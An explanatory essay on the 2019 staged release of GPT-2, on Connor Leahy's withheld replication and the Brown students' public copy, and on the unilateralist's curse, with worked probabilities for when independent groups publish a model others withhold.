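# Releasing an AI model that other researchers want withheld: the individual's decision and the making of publication norms

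## What OpenAI withheld in 2019, and what a publication norm is

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually publish what they build, but occasionally a group withholds a model because it worries that others will misuse it. Anyone else who can build the same model may still publish it, and a single release undoes everyone else's decision to withhold it. A *unilateral release* occurs when one person or group publishes a model or result while others who could publish it have chosen to wait. How often this happens depends partly on the field's *publication norms*, the shared, informal expectations about what researchers release, when, and after what checks.

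The best-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not release in full until that November.

### Models, weights and what there is to publish

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. It works through a text from left to right, so that the probability of a whole passage is a product of smaller ones:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

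Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To generate text, a user supplies an opening. The program computes the probability of each possible next word, draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

These probabilities come from a very long formula whose adjustable numbers are called *parameters*. Training starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them, over millions of pages, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The learned values are the model's *weights*. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, a newsletter essay on open-source AI, calls them the core of a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or alter it by training it further on other text, which is called fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2,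 describes fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews so that it could write reviews for a given star rating and product category. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, in a file of somewhat more than five gigabytes.

Researchers can publish a paper, code and weights separately, and what they publish determines how much work is left for an outsider. Someone who has only the paper must write the programs, collect the data and pay for the training. Having the code saves the programming, and having the weights also saves the training run, which is most of the cost for a large model. Code and weights also differ legally. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) points out that open-source licences cover a model's architecture, which is software, but not its parameters, which are data.

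Researchers do publish code without model weights. Of 146 code intelligence papers examined in *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025), 65 shared code, 57 shared data and only 15 shared weights. According to the survey, few people needed the weights of earlier models because those models were simple, but demand should grow because large models are so expensive to reproduce.

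A developer can also release a model partially, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. It borrows researcher Irene Solaiman's scale, which runs from fully closed models to fully open ones, with training data included. The options in between include staged release and gated access, where the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface. Firms today often publish a technical paper or a "model card" alongside a model, but *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) finds that these typically contain too little detail for anyone to rebuild the model. GPT-2's documentation was fuller, which is a large part of why the case unfolded as it did.

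### A field used to openness

In 2019, machine learning already had a publication norm that favoured release. In *AI's Linux Moment*, the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré (2023) traces the field's strong open-source tradition back to the beginning of deep learning. Large firms followed this tradition too. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and OpenAI released the first GPT the same year.

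No authority enforces a publication norm, but it determines who is expected to justify their choice. In an open field, a lab that withholds something owes its colleagues a reason. Under a norm of withholding, the person who wants to publish while others wait would have to give one. A norm of withholding is also easier to undermine, because one lab that keeps its model secret leaves the rest of the field open, while one lab that publishes what all the others are holding back makes their restraint ineffective.

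*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, suggests that openness was more a custom than something researchers demanded. Support for compulsory sharing was lower for what someone would need to rebuild the work, such as the code, training data or trained model, than for a high-level description of methods. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to agree that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of a publication before releasing it.

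### The announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a post on 14 February 2019, describing it as a direct scale-up of the first GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. It was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI followed outbound links from the forum Reddit that had received at least three "karma", a measure of users' approval. OpenAI estimated that the model produced a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in the data. The model could also repeat itself, change topic for no reason, or describe fires burning under water.

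The lab released a paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It believed that AI researchers would eventually have to deal with publication norms, as those in biotechnology and computer security had been doing for years. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work and publish it, but hoped that fewer organisations would be able to do so at first and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly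 again in six months.

In the February post, OpenAI did not say whether or when it would release the full model. It added the phrase "staged release" in a May update to the post, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. Readers in February were therefore arguing about what looked like an outright refusal.

### Four sizes in nine months

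| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Count in early reports | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | Technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

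The two sets of figures refer to the same models. OpenAI had miscounted, as its notes to the code repository, *gpt-2*, explain.

In May OpenAI justified releasing the 355-million-parameter version partly on the grounds that many others could already train something similar. It wrote that this version's misuse risk was higher than the small model's but substantially lower than the full model's. The lab also began sharing the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security.

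By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and no one had publicly released a full-size model. The company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted similar staged approaches for their own models. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It planned to publish the full version within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model led it to reconsider. By the end of August, one student had rebuilt the full model and withheld it, and two others had published theirs.

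OpenAI made its last release, the full GPT-2, on 5 November, the date of ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### The argument in February

Most academic specialists in language processing disliked the decision. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and did not deserve the coverage, and that OpenAI had withheld it to get that coverage. Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models.

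The way OpenAI handled the press gave some support to the charge that it was seeking publicity. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI briefed selected journalists in advance on condition that they all publish at the same hour. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, objected that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at Nvidia, accused the lab of using danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, joked that every new human could spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

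Some of this anger was about the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous, which OpenAI had not quite made. Its representatives later said that they had been unsure whether the model was safe but had never known it to be dangerous, and that they were worried about text generators in general. The Next Web still blamed the lab for encouraging headlines about an AI too dangerous to release by putting a research result and an essay on release ethics in the same email.

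Zachary Lipton (2019), on the blog *Approximately Correct*, roughly held that OpenAI could want attention and also be really worried. Ryan Lowe of McGill University, in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), likewise reported the theory that OpenAI was seeking hype, but still saw legitimate reasons for caution about a text generator of fully human quality. The lab's motives do not settle whether withholding the model did any good, and on that question Lipton had a more serious objection. He wrote that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work, a step one would expect within a month or two from any of dozens of equally strong labs, and he questioned what withholding it achieved. When a reader pointed him to OpenAI's answer about buying time for discussion, Lipton replied that attempting to address an objection is different from answering it convincingly.

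The online magazine The Gradient published a full case for each side. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society's only defense against the destructive kind is to restrict access, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. In his example, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few viewers knew that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop has done little harm in thirty years because everyone knows. Zhang added that open code lets researchers check one another's claims. He believed OpenAI was the first AI lab to refuse to open-source its work on safety grounds, and said other labs might copy its secrecy. He wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date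 if it really thought the model was dangerous.

Zhang also thought the text was too incoherent to be directly useful to a malicious actor. In OpenAI's showpiece story, a herd of unicorns has a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. This argument was somewhat weakened when Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's developers, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong set of samples. Zhang added a correction saying that the unselected outputs were much closer in quality to the selected ones than he had thought.

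Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered Zhang in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He doubted the comparison with Photoshop because people mostly make claims in words and use pictures to support them. His main fear was astroturfing, or faked popular support. When someone flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, their near-identical wording exposed the campaign. A model like GPT-2 could word every comment differently at almost no cost. Readers who know that such fakes exist still can't tell which comments are fake, so Zhang's remedy looks weaker for short anonymous text than for doctored photographs.

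Zelikman also disputed the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special, and its test results partly support him. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text: it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct word. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing evenly among ten words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6, where the previous record was 99 and people score about 1 or 2. On a large set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell only from 18.3 to 17.48, though the previous record-holder had trained on that set and GPT-2 had not. Zelikman granted that the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power, so OpenAI had no secret method to protect by withholding the model. He still favoured restraint, partly so that the field could practise such decisions on a model with limited stakes.

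To judge what withholding the model had achieved, Howard estimated the cost of reproducing it. The first GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. The withheld model had ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors, or ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each, which comes to about $50,000 for the month. Trial and error might double that. The estimate is rough, because he assumed that faster training methods would offset a longer training run, and he treated the code as available when OpenAI had released only the sampling part. But it was close to the figure of about $43,000 that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later gave for the computing cost of the original run.

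Howard drew conflicting conclusions from this figure, and when asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He thought a couple of months' warning was worth having. Security researchers who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details, and he did not want AI to adopt a looser standard. But a price of $100,000 would stop small organisations that wanted to study the model or build defences against it, without stopping a foreign government from running a disinformation campaign.

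Howard, Lipton and Zelikman disagreed about nearly everything else, but all three expected an equivalent model from somebody outside OpenAI within months.

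## Two replications of GPT-2: one withheld, one released

About six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University released the first public model close to the full version. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had announced his own replication in June 2019 but decided a week later not to publish it.

### Free chips and 200 hours

Leahy studied computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), his technical account of the project, he estimated that he had worked on it for about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. He spent €600–800 on collecting the data, testing the code and running experiments. Before the project, he had never used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, or the Google chips on which he trained his copy.

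Leahy paid nothing for the training run because Google covered it through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lends its chips to researchers for free. He told Toby Shevlane, who interviewed people on both sides of the GPT-2 affair for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, that the computing was worth about $43,000. That is close to the $50,000 Howard had estimated in February.

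Leahy's first allotment of chips had too little memory for a model this size, and he had more or less given up when Google's team wrote to ask how he was finding the hardware. He sent detailed feedback, and the team then asked whether he was working on a paper or blog post. He replied that he had been trying to build GPT-2 but would need a full "pod", a large block of connected chips, and they offered him one. He told Shevlane that he almost fell off his chair when he got the email during a lecture. He trained the model for about a week on a pod that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's machine.

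Leahy guessed that somebody at Google found the whole thing funny. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown students, gave Shevlane a more convincing explanation. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to particular hardware, so anyone who builds on a model trained with Google's chips will find it easiest to keep using them. Google was competing with the chip-maker Nvidia and wanted papers that showed what its chips could do. Howard's estimate of the price was about right, but he had expected small groups to have to pay it.

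OpenAI had also done much of the programming. Its sampling code contained the structure of the model, which Leahy estimated was about 80% of what he needed. He had to write the parts that read the data and ran the training. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same if they had been given the chips.

### The announcement and two conversations

Leahy told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI for a large organisation hoarding information out of greed. The air of danger around GPT-2 also made copying the model more exciting for Leahy, who called himself a "curious hacker". He thought it would put off established researchers, who had reputations to protect.

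On 6 June he published the technical post and a much longer essay defending his plan, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He said he would release the full model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He asked people who disagreed to write to him, and later said he had read every message.

By then Leahy had already published his training code, instructions for rebuilding the dataset, and two smaller models. One of these, PrettyBig, was slightly larger than the version OpenAI had released in May, which put him slightly ahead of OpenAI's schedule. He only had to decide whether to publish the weights of his largest model.

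The announcement spread well beyond AI research, and Leahy thought most people who answered him favoured release. Rowan Zellers shared the post and commented that it reflected badly on staged release if an undergraduate could reproduce GPT-2. Zellers was lead author on Grover, a model his team had built to write fake news articles so that they could study how to detect them.

Leahy had emailed OpenAI as he published. The next day he spoke by video for about an hour with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu. Clark described possible misuse in more detail than OpenAI's public post had, citing Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy also learned that OpenAI had discussed the decision internally much more than he had thought. The call improved his opinion of the lab and made him somewhat more worried about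 the model, but he still meant to release it.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris granted that releasing this model would probably do little direct harm, but argued that researchers needed to get used to respecting one another's delays before anybody built something truly dangerous. Leahy told Shevlane that this completely changed his mind. He did not want to become the famous first example of someone breaking such a norm.

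Leahy published his reversal, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, on 13 June, seven days after the announcement. He wrote that he still stood by most of his first essay, although some of its arguments now seemed weaker to him. He decided against release because his original reasoning had left out the effect on the next researcher who wants time to check a model and expects colleagues to mock the delay. He had also stopped thinking of OpenAI as a greedy giant and took the risk of misuse more seriously, but neither change had been enough to stop him. He had not turned against open models in general, and the following year he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built and released language models and argued for doing so.

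### How good the copy was

Leahy's model was much weaker than he had believed. With OpenAI's help, he measured its perplexity, where lower is better, on three standard collections of text. One divided by the perplexity gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct word. The perplexities below come from Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), and the percentages follow from them.

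| Test | GPT-2: perplexity | GPT-2: typical probability of the correct word | Leahy's copy: perplexity | Leahy's copy: typical probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 5.4% | 43.79 | 2.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long passage) | 8.63 | 11.6% | 109.47 | 0.9% |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 36.51 | 2.7% | 202.29 | 0.5% |

These differences build up as a text gets longer. Over ten words of a typical Wikipedia article, GPT-2 would give the actual wording about 5,000 times the probability that Leahy's copy would. The gap is widest on LAMBADA, where Leahy's copy did worse than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had broken.

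Leahy now thought that his model was less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February. OpenAI had not published its training code or all of its settings, so he had guessed several of the settings. He used a different method for adjusting the weights because the standard one needed more memory than his chips had. He also scraped his own web pages and guessed how OpenAI had joined its pages into one stream of text. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and had mainly used too little data. Zellers thought the copy would have been far better with more money and another month.

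Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He was tempted to try, but held back. He also worried that somebody else could start from his weights and train a strong model with much less computing than it would take from scratch, which was a practical reason to withhold even a poor copy. He added that releasing it would undermine his message anyway.

He knew none of this when he set a release date. In the *Addendum* he admitted that he had let training text leak into his tests and had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples he had shown came from a version about halfway through training. He had assumed the model was as strong as OpenAI's because he had as much hardware and had followed the paper as closely as he could. He wrote that once he realised what he might have, he "got cold feet" and acted rashly.

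Leahy's decision is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, counted him among the people OpenAI's example had influenced, and wrote that he withheld his copy precisely to help establish norms for responsible release. She was right about his reason, but her article presents the copy as a successful replication, which it was not. The public lost very little when Leahy withheld it, and he gave up very little himself, so the case doesn't show whether he would have withheld a model that worked.

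The case is better evidence that the person deciding whether to release a model can badly misjudge it. Leahy's overestimate of his model did no harm, but tests as careless as his could just as well lead someone to underestimate a dangerous one.

### Argument, respect or status

Readers in an online discussion disagreed about why Leahy had changed his mind. One commenter thought he did so because people had made him feel valued. Leahy had written that he tended to assume the worst and had expected OpenAI to ignore or antagonise him. The commenter guessed that Leahy would have released the model out of spite if the same argument had reached him as an anonymous insult.

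The person who started the discussion pointed out that OpenAI's staff had been friendly to Leahy for an hour without changing his decision. Leahy had also promised to read everybody's objections, which he didn't need to do if he only wanted the attention of important people, and he had given serious answers to some very snide comments. The commenter then narrowed the claim, saying that respect had not been the reason for the reversal, but that Leahy would not have listened to the reason without it.

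That version is easier to defend, and the two calls fit it reasonably well. Both were respectful and only the second changed the decision, so respect alone was not enough. But the calls don't isolate the effect of the argument. Leahy greatly admired MIRI's work, so Shlegeris's opinion may have counted for more with him than OpenAI's. Shlegeris also spoke to him after OpenAI had softened his view of the other side. And because Shlegeris granted at the start that the model was probably harmless, Leahy could change his decision without retracting most of what he had written the week before.

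The same commenter had a less flattering theory, that concern for status had influenced Leahy's decision. Leahy had written a long essay about the importance of what he had done, and then it turned out that the model did not work, which must have been embarrassing. Refusing to publish on principle made him look better than releasing a failed copy would have, and this motive could have affected him without his being aware of it.

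Leahy, however, said in a comment under his post that discovering the failure had at first made him more willing to release the model, because most of the safety concerns had gone. He could have published it and apologised. He described withholding it as mostly symbolic, a way to signal good faith before somebody else managed to replicate GPT-2.

People can't reliably report their own motives, especially ones they may be unaware of, so this comment can't refute the status theory. But the theory would have explained a release about equally well, since the student would also have become well known for defying OpenAI. It is therefore little help in predicting which replicators will listen to objections. The dispute may not matter much to a developer who hopes to persuade the next replicator, since the developer has to make the argument in some conversation anyway, and a polite one takes about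 an hour.

### The Brown release

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and noted that nobody had yet made a full-size model public. Two days later Gokaslan and his fellow student Vanya Cohen released one. *OpenGPT-2*, their post with colleagues, provided the weights to anyone who wanted them, along with a web page for generating text.

Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the training code for Grover. Grover's team had followed OpenAI's example and withheld its largest model, but had published the code needed to train one. The Brown students could keep most of Grover's settings, which spared them much of the guesswork that had defeated Leahy. For data, they followed OpenAI's method of collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. They removed Wikipedia, because several tests draw on it, and dropped near-duplicates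 and very short documents. They published this dataset too.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported that their copy had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, despite the differences in training data. Shevlane judges it generally a little worse than the largest version of GPT-2 and better than the second largest, which OpenAI had released two days before.

The post put the cost of training the model at about $50,000. An earlier version had given $500,000, the value of all the computing that Google had donated to the project, and a reader remarked that "you can too" was true only of people with half a million dollars to spare. The students soon removed the $500,000 figure because they thought it misleading. They had trained ten models with different approaches, and the first had turned out best, so most of the computing had gone to waste. Gokaslan told Shevlane that somebody willing to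 wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000. By June 2024, training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

Gokaslan and Cohen justified the release partly by how easy the replication had been. They argued that if two newcomers could replicate GPT-2, an overwhelming number of interested parties could too, and that a delay that depended on the difficulty of replication protected nobody. They also believed that large language models were the best tools for recognising text written by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

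OpenAI came to accept part of this. The November version of its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), concedes that motivated actors could replicate the results even if OpenAI never published the full model. It notes that the Brown students released their copy partly to show that replication was feasible.

But the two students' demonstration relied on a lot of help. Google gave them computing and the Grover team gave them working code, while Leahy, who had the computing but not the code, failed. Even when many people can build a model, publishing it makes it available to people who can't. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, but none of them had released a full-size version. The two students chose to release theirs, so on 22 August a spammer who could not have trained the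 model could download it.

### Private contact or public notice

Leahy announced his planned release 25 days in advance, said what would change his mind, and decided against it when somebody met that condition. The Brown students announced their decision only once the weights were online, when objections could no longer prevent the release. But they knew much better what they were releasing, because they had tested their model properly before writing about it. If Leahy had done the same, he might never have announced a release.

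The researchers in the two cases also differed in their contact with OpenAI. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's authors, without success. The students had been asking for technical details about the model and its evaluation, and according to Shevlane they never spoke to OpenAI's policy team about their plan to publish. The unanswered emails therefore don't show that OpenAI turned down a chance to discuss the release. But OpenAI may have missed a warning by not replying, since people who ask how to reproduce a withheld model will probably soon succeed.

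Commenters online disagreed about whether Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before he announced a release date. One thought a cooperative person would have done so. Leahy could have explained his plan, offered OpenAI time to talk, and gone public several days later if he heard nothing or still disagreed. This commenter thought a public ultimatum made cooperation harder, and that Leahy would have lost nothing by waiting because he could still publish his reasons afterwards.

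The person who had started the discussion doubted that a student could expect any answer from a large organisation. The public announcement had also brought in people Leahy would not have known to ask. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without the announcement. Another participant added that a norm becomes established when people can see others follow it, and that readers who had first sided with Leahy might change sides with him.

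The critic replied that these benefits were visible only in hindsight, and that people should judge Leahy's choice by what he knew on 6 June. The critic added that it would be deceptive to announce a defiant plan while expecting to change one's mind publicly. When the other participant compared Leahy's open invitation to registering a scientific study in advance, the critic withdrew the word "deceptive" but still thought the damage to cooperation outweighed the benefits.

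The critic has the stronger argument, mainly because OpenAI failed to persuade Leahy. If he had written to OpenAI privately first, he would presumably have had the same conversation with Clark and still intended to release the model. He would then have announced his plan a week or so later, and Shlegeris could have read it then. In the meantime, OpenAI might have helped him find out that his model did not work before thousands of people read that it did. Announcing a release date publicly also makes it harder to back down. Leahy reduced that problem by saying at the top of his essay that he was ready to be proved wrong, but few people who announce a plan do this.

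A student could still reasonably doubt that OpenAI would answer. In its August update, OpenAI said that when it wanted to discuss unreleased models with other organisations, it was often unclear whom to contact. A student with a copy of somebody else's model had even less guidance. Leahy got a call within a day of sending his email, but he sent it as he published his plan, so his case doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a private message from an unknown undergraduate.

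Leahy's publicity also affected the Brown students' dealings with Google. They had first applied for computing through Google's website without success, then found someone at their university who knew the head of the programme. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the head was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly, because Leahy had drawn too much attention and Google did not want press reports that it was handing out "lots of dangerous compute".

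## Why independent judgement leads to too many releases

In August 2019 two students made a full-size copy of GPT-2 public, and they didn't need the agreement of anyone else who had rebuilt the model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a group whose members can each act alone in this way will act too often, even if every member means well and nobody is biased towards acting. They called this tendency the *unilateralist's curse*.

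### The chance that somebody publishes

Suppose N groups each have a copy of the same model, and each wants to publish it only if that would be good for the world. Publication has a true value, V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. No group knows V*, but each has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error d. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

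A group publishes if its estimate is positive, which happens when d is greater than −V*. It therefore withholds the model with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N groups withhold it is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one group publishes is whatever remains:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each group is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If V* is −1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single group would publish by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes rises to 49.9% with four groups, 58% with five and 82% with ten. It approaches certainty as more groups join, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it.

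The result depends heavily on how bad publication is compared with the size of the errors. With five groups, at least one publishes 97% of the time if V* is zero, but only 11% of the time if it is −2 and less than 1% if it is −3. People would rarely publish a very dangerous model by mistake if they could judge it as accurately as an ordinary one, but they probably make larger errors about dangers nobody has seen before. If the harm and the spread of the errors are both three times as large, the chance is 58% again.

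By the same arithmetic, good releases are also more likely when several groups decide independently. If V* is +1, all five groups withhold the model only about once in 10,000 cases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this benefit in international politics, where other states would probably adopt a single state's solution to the alignment problem if that state shared it.

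Economists call a similar problem in auctions the *winner's curse*. Several bidders estimate what an object is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. With five estimates and the errors assumed above, the highest is on average 1.16 units above the true value. Unlike overpaying at an auction, which mostly hurts the winner, publishing because of an overoptimistic estimate can hurt everyone.

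The average of the five estimates may be quite accurate. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a large group's majority is very likely to be right if its members judge independently and are each right more than half the time. But when anyone can publish, the decision depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less accurate as the group grows.

### How the groups could publish less often

Bostrom and colleagues propose the *principle of conformity* as a remedy. Under this principle, people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would no longer be expected to act too often. The principle does not specify how to achieve this. The percentages below are calculated from their assumptions for five groups that each have a copy of the same model.

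| How the groups decide | Chance of publishing a harmful model (V* = −1) | Chance of publishing a beneficial model (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any group publishes if its own estimate is positive | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Any group publishes if its own estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| One group, picked arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| The groups take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The groups average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
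| Every group must agree to publish | 0.01% | 42% |

Pooling information does best because independent errors tend to cancel out. The five groups would have to find one another, exchange their test results honestly and agree on what the results meant. This is impossible for some discoveries, such as how to make a virus spread through the air, because even telling colleagues may do harm. Model developers, however, can share test results without sharing the weights. Solaiman and colleagues describe how the Grover team did roughly this in 2019, when it analysed how people might misuse its model and discussed the findings with other researchers, including some at OpenAI. Leahy's public consultation also did some of this. But well-informed people can still disagree, and then the groups need some way to decide.

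A group can also reduce its own errors. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about organisations that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a proposal correctly 90% of the time. If the proposal is bad, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about 65%. If internal and external critics looked for flaws in each evaluation and cut the error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would fall to about 26%. Leahy's careless tests suggest that a replicator could benefit a lot from such criticism, even before considering the other groups.

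A group that can't consult anyone can still raise its own threshold, and publish only if it estimates the value of publication to be well above zero. Its decision matters only when every other group withholds the model, because otherwise the model becomes public anyway. It should therefore ask what publication is worth given that everyone else has decided against it. Bidders who understand the winner's curse similarly bid less than they think the object is worth.

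To work out how far to raise the threshold, the groups need some idea of how often publication is good. Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, so that good and bad initiatives are equally common. If all N groups use the same threshold T, the best one is the value of T that maximises

∫ V · p(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

where p(V) is the probability density of each possible true value. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T. A group on its own should act on any positive estimate, so its threshold is zero. The best threshold is 0.54 for two groups, about 1 for four and 1.13 for five. These figures assume that each group knows how many others there are and that all of them apply the same rule.

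*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the game theory of such decisions, argues that the curse afflicts agents who naively follow their own impressions, a condition people often leave out when they describe it. Suppose fifteen scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. If the other fourteen would publish whenever their impressions were favourable, their silence means that all their impressions were unfavourable. A rational fifteenth scientist would then stay silent too, even if his own impression was favourable. But if all fifteen reason this way and stay silent whatever their impressions, they learn nothing from one another's silence, and each should trust his own impression again.

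The essay describes a stable solution in which scientists act on a favourable impression only some of the time. If wrongly publishing and wrongly staying silent are equally bad, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all follow their impressions. Adding more scientists barely changes the 43% figure, but a majority vote among the fifteen scientists would reduce it to under 2%.

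The objection is correct, and Bostrom and colleagues largely anticipated it. They agree that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse without communicating, but doubt that people can usually do the calculation this requires. The essay's ideal scientists publish a harmful paper nearly half the time, so even they would have good reason to talk to one another.

When discussion fails, the groups can agree to follow someone else's decision even if they think it is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". In their simplest example the tallest person decides, which removes the group's bias because height is unrelated to optimism. When several groups have replicated one model, the original developer would be a more natural choice, because every replicator knows who that is and the groups don't need to meet. But the replicators would inherit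 any mistake the developer made, and a developer that sells access to its model has a reason to keep copies off the market.

Laws and customs can settle who decides, and many people already accept them. National laws help less when the groups are in different countries, because the country most in favour of publication can permit it for everyone. Researchers can also create a new procedure, as American biologists did before the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA in 1975.

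A real vote requires a list of voters, and the losers must accept the result. Groups that thought it wrong to build a copy would not be on the list, which tilts the vote towards publication. A group that intended to publish whatever the result could sway the others without giving up anything itself, so Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it. They also consider giving a vote to everyone publication would affect, but outsiders may know too little to vote well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that telling outsiders what they need to know can itself amount to publication.

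In an imagined vote, each group considers how a majority would vote and acts accordingly. The groups don't need to communicate, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The result also depends on who they imagine voting. In June 2019 most of the people who answered Leahy seemed to favour release, while the groups that had told OpenAI about their copies were keeping them private. A replicator could have concluded that he should publish if he imagined the whole field voting, but not if he imagined only the other groups with copies voting.

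### Shared mistakes and other departures from the model

The people who rebuilt GPT-2 had read the same paper, seen the same samples and followed the same public argument, so their opinions about it were not independent, and a single misleading claim could have fooled all of them. One can represent this by splitting each group's error into a part that all groups share and a private part. The correlation between two groups' errors is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. With V* still at −1, the chance that somebody publishes changes as follows.

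| Correlation between errors | Five groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 30% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

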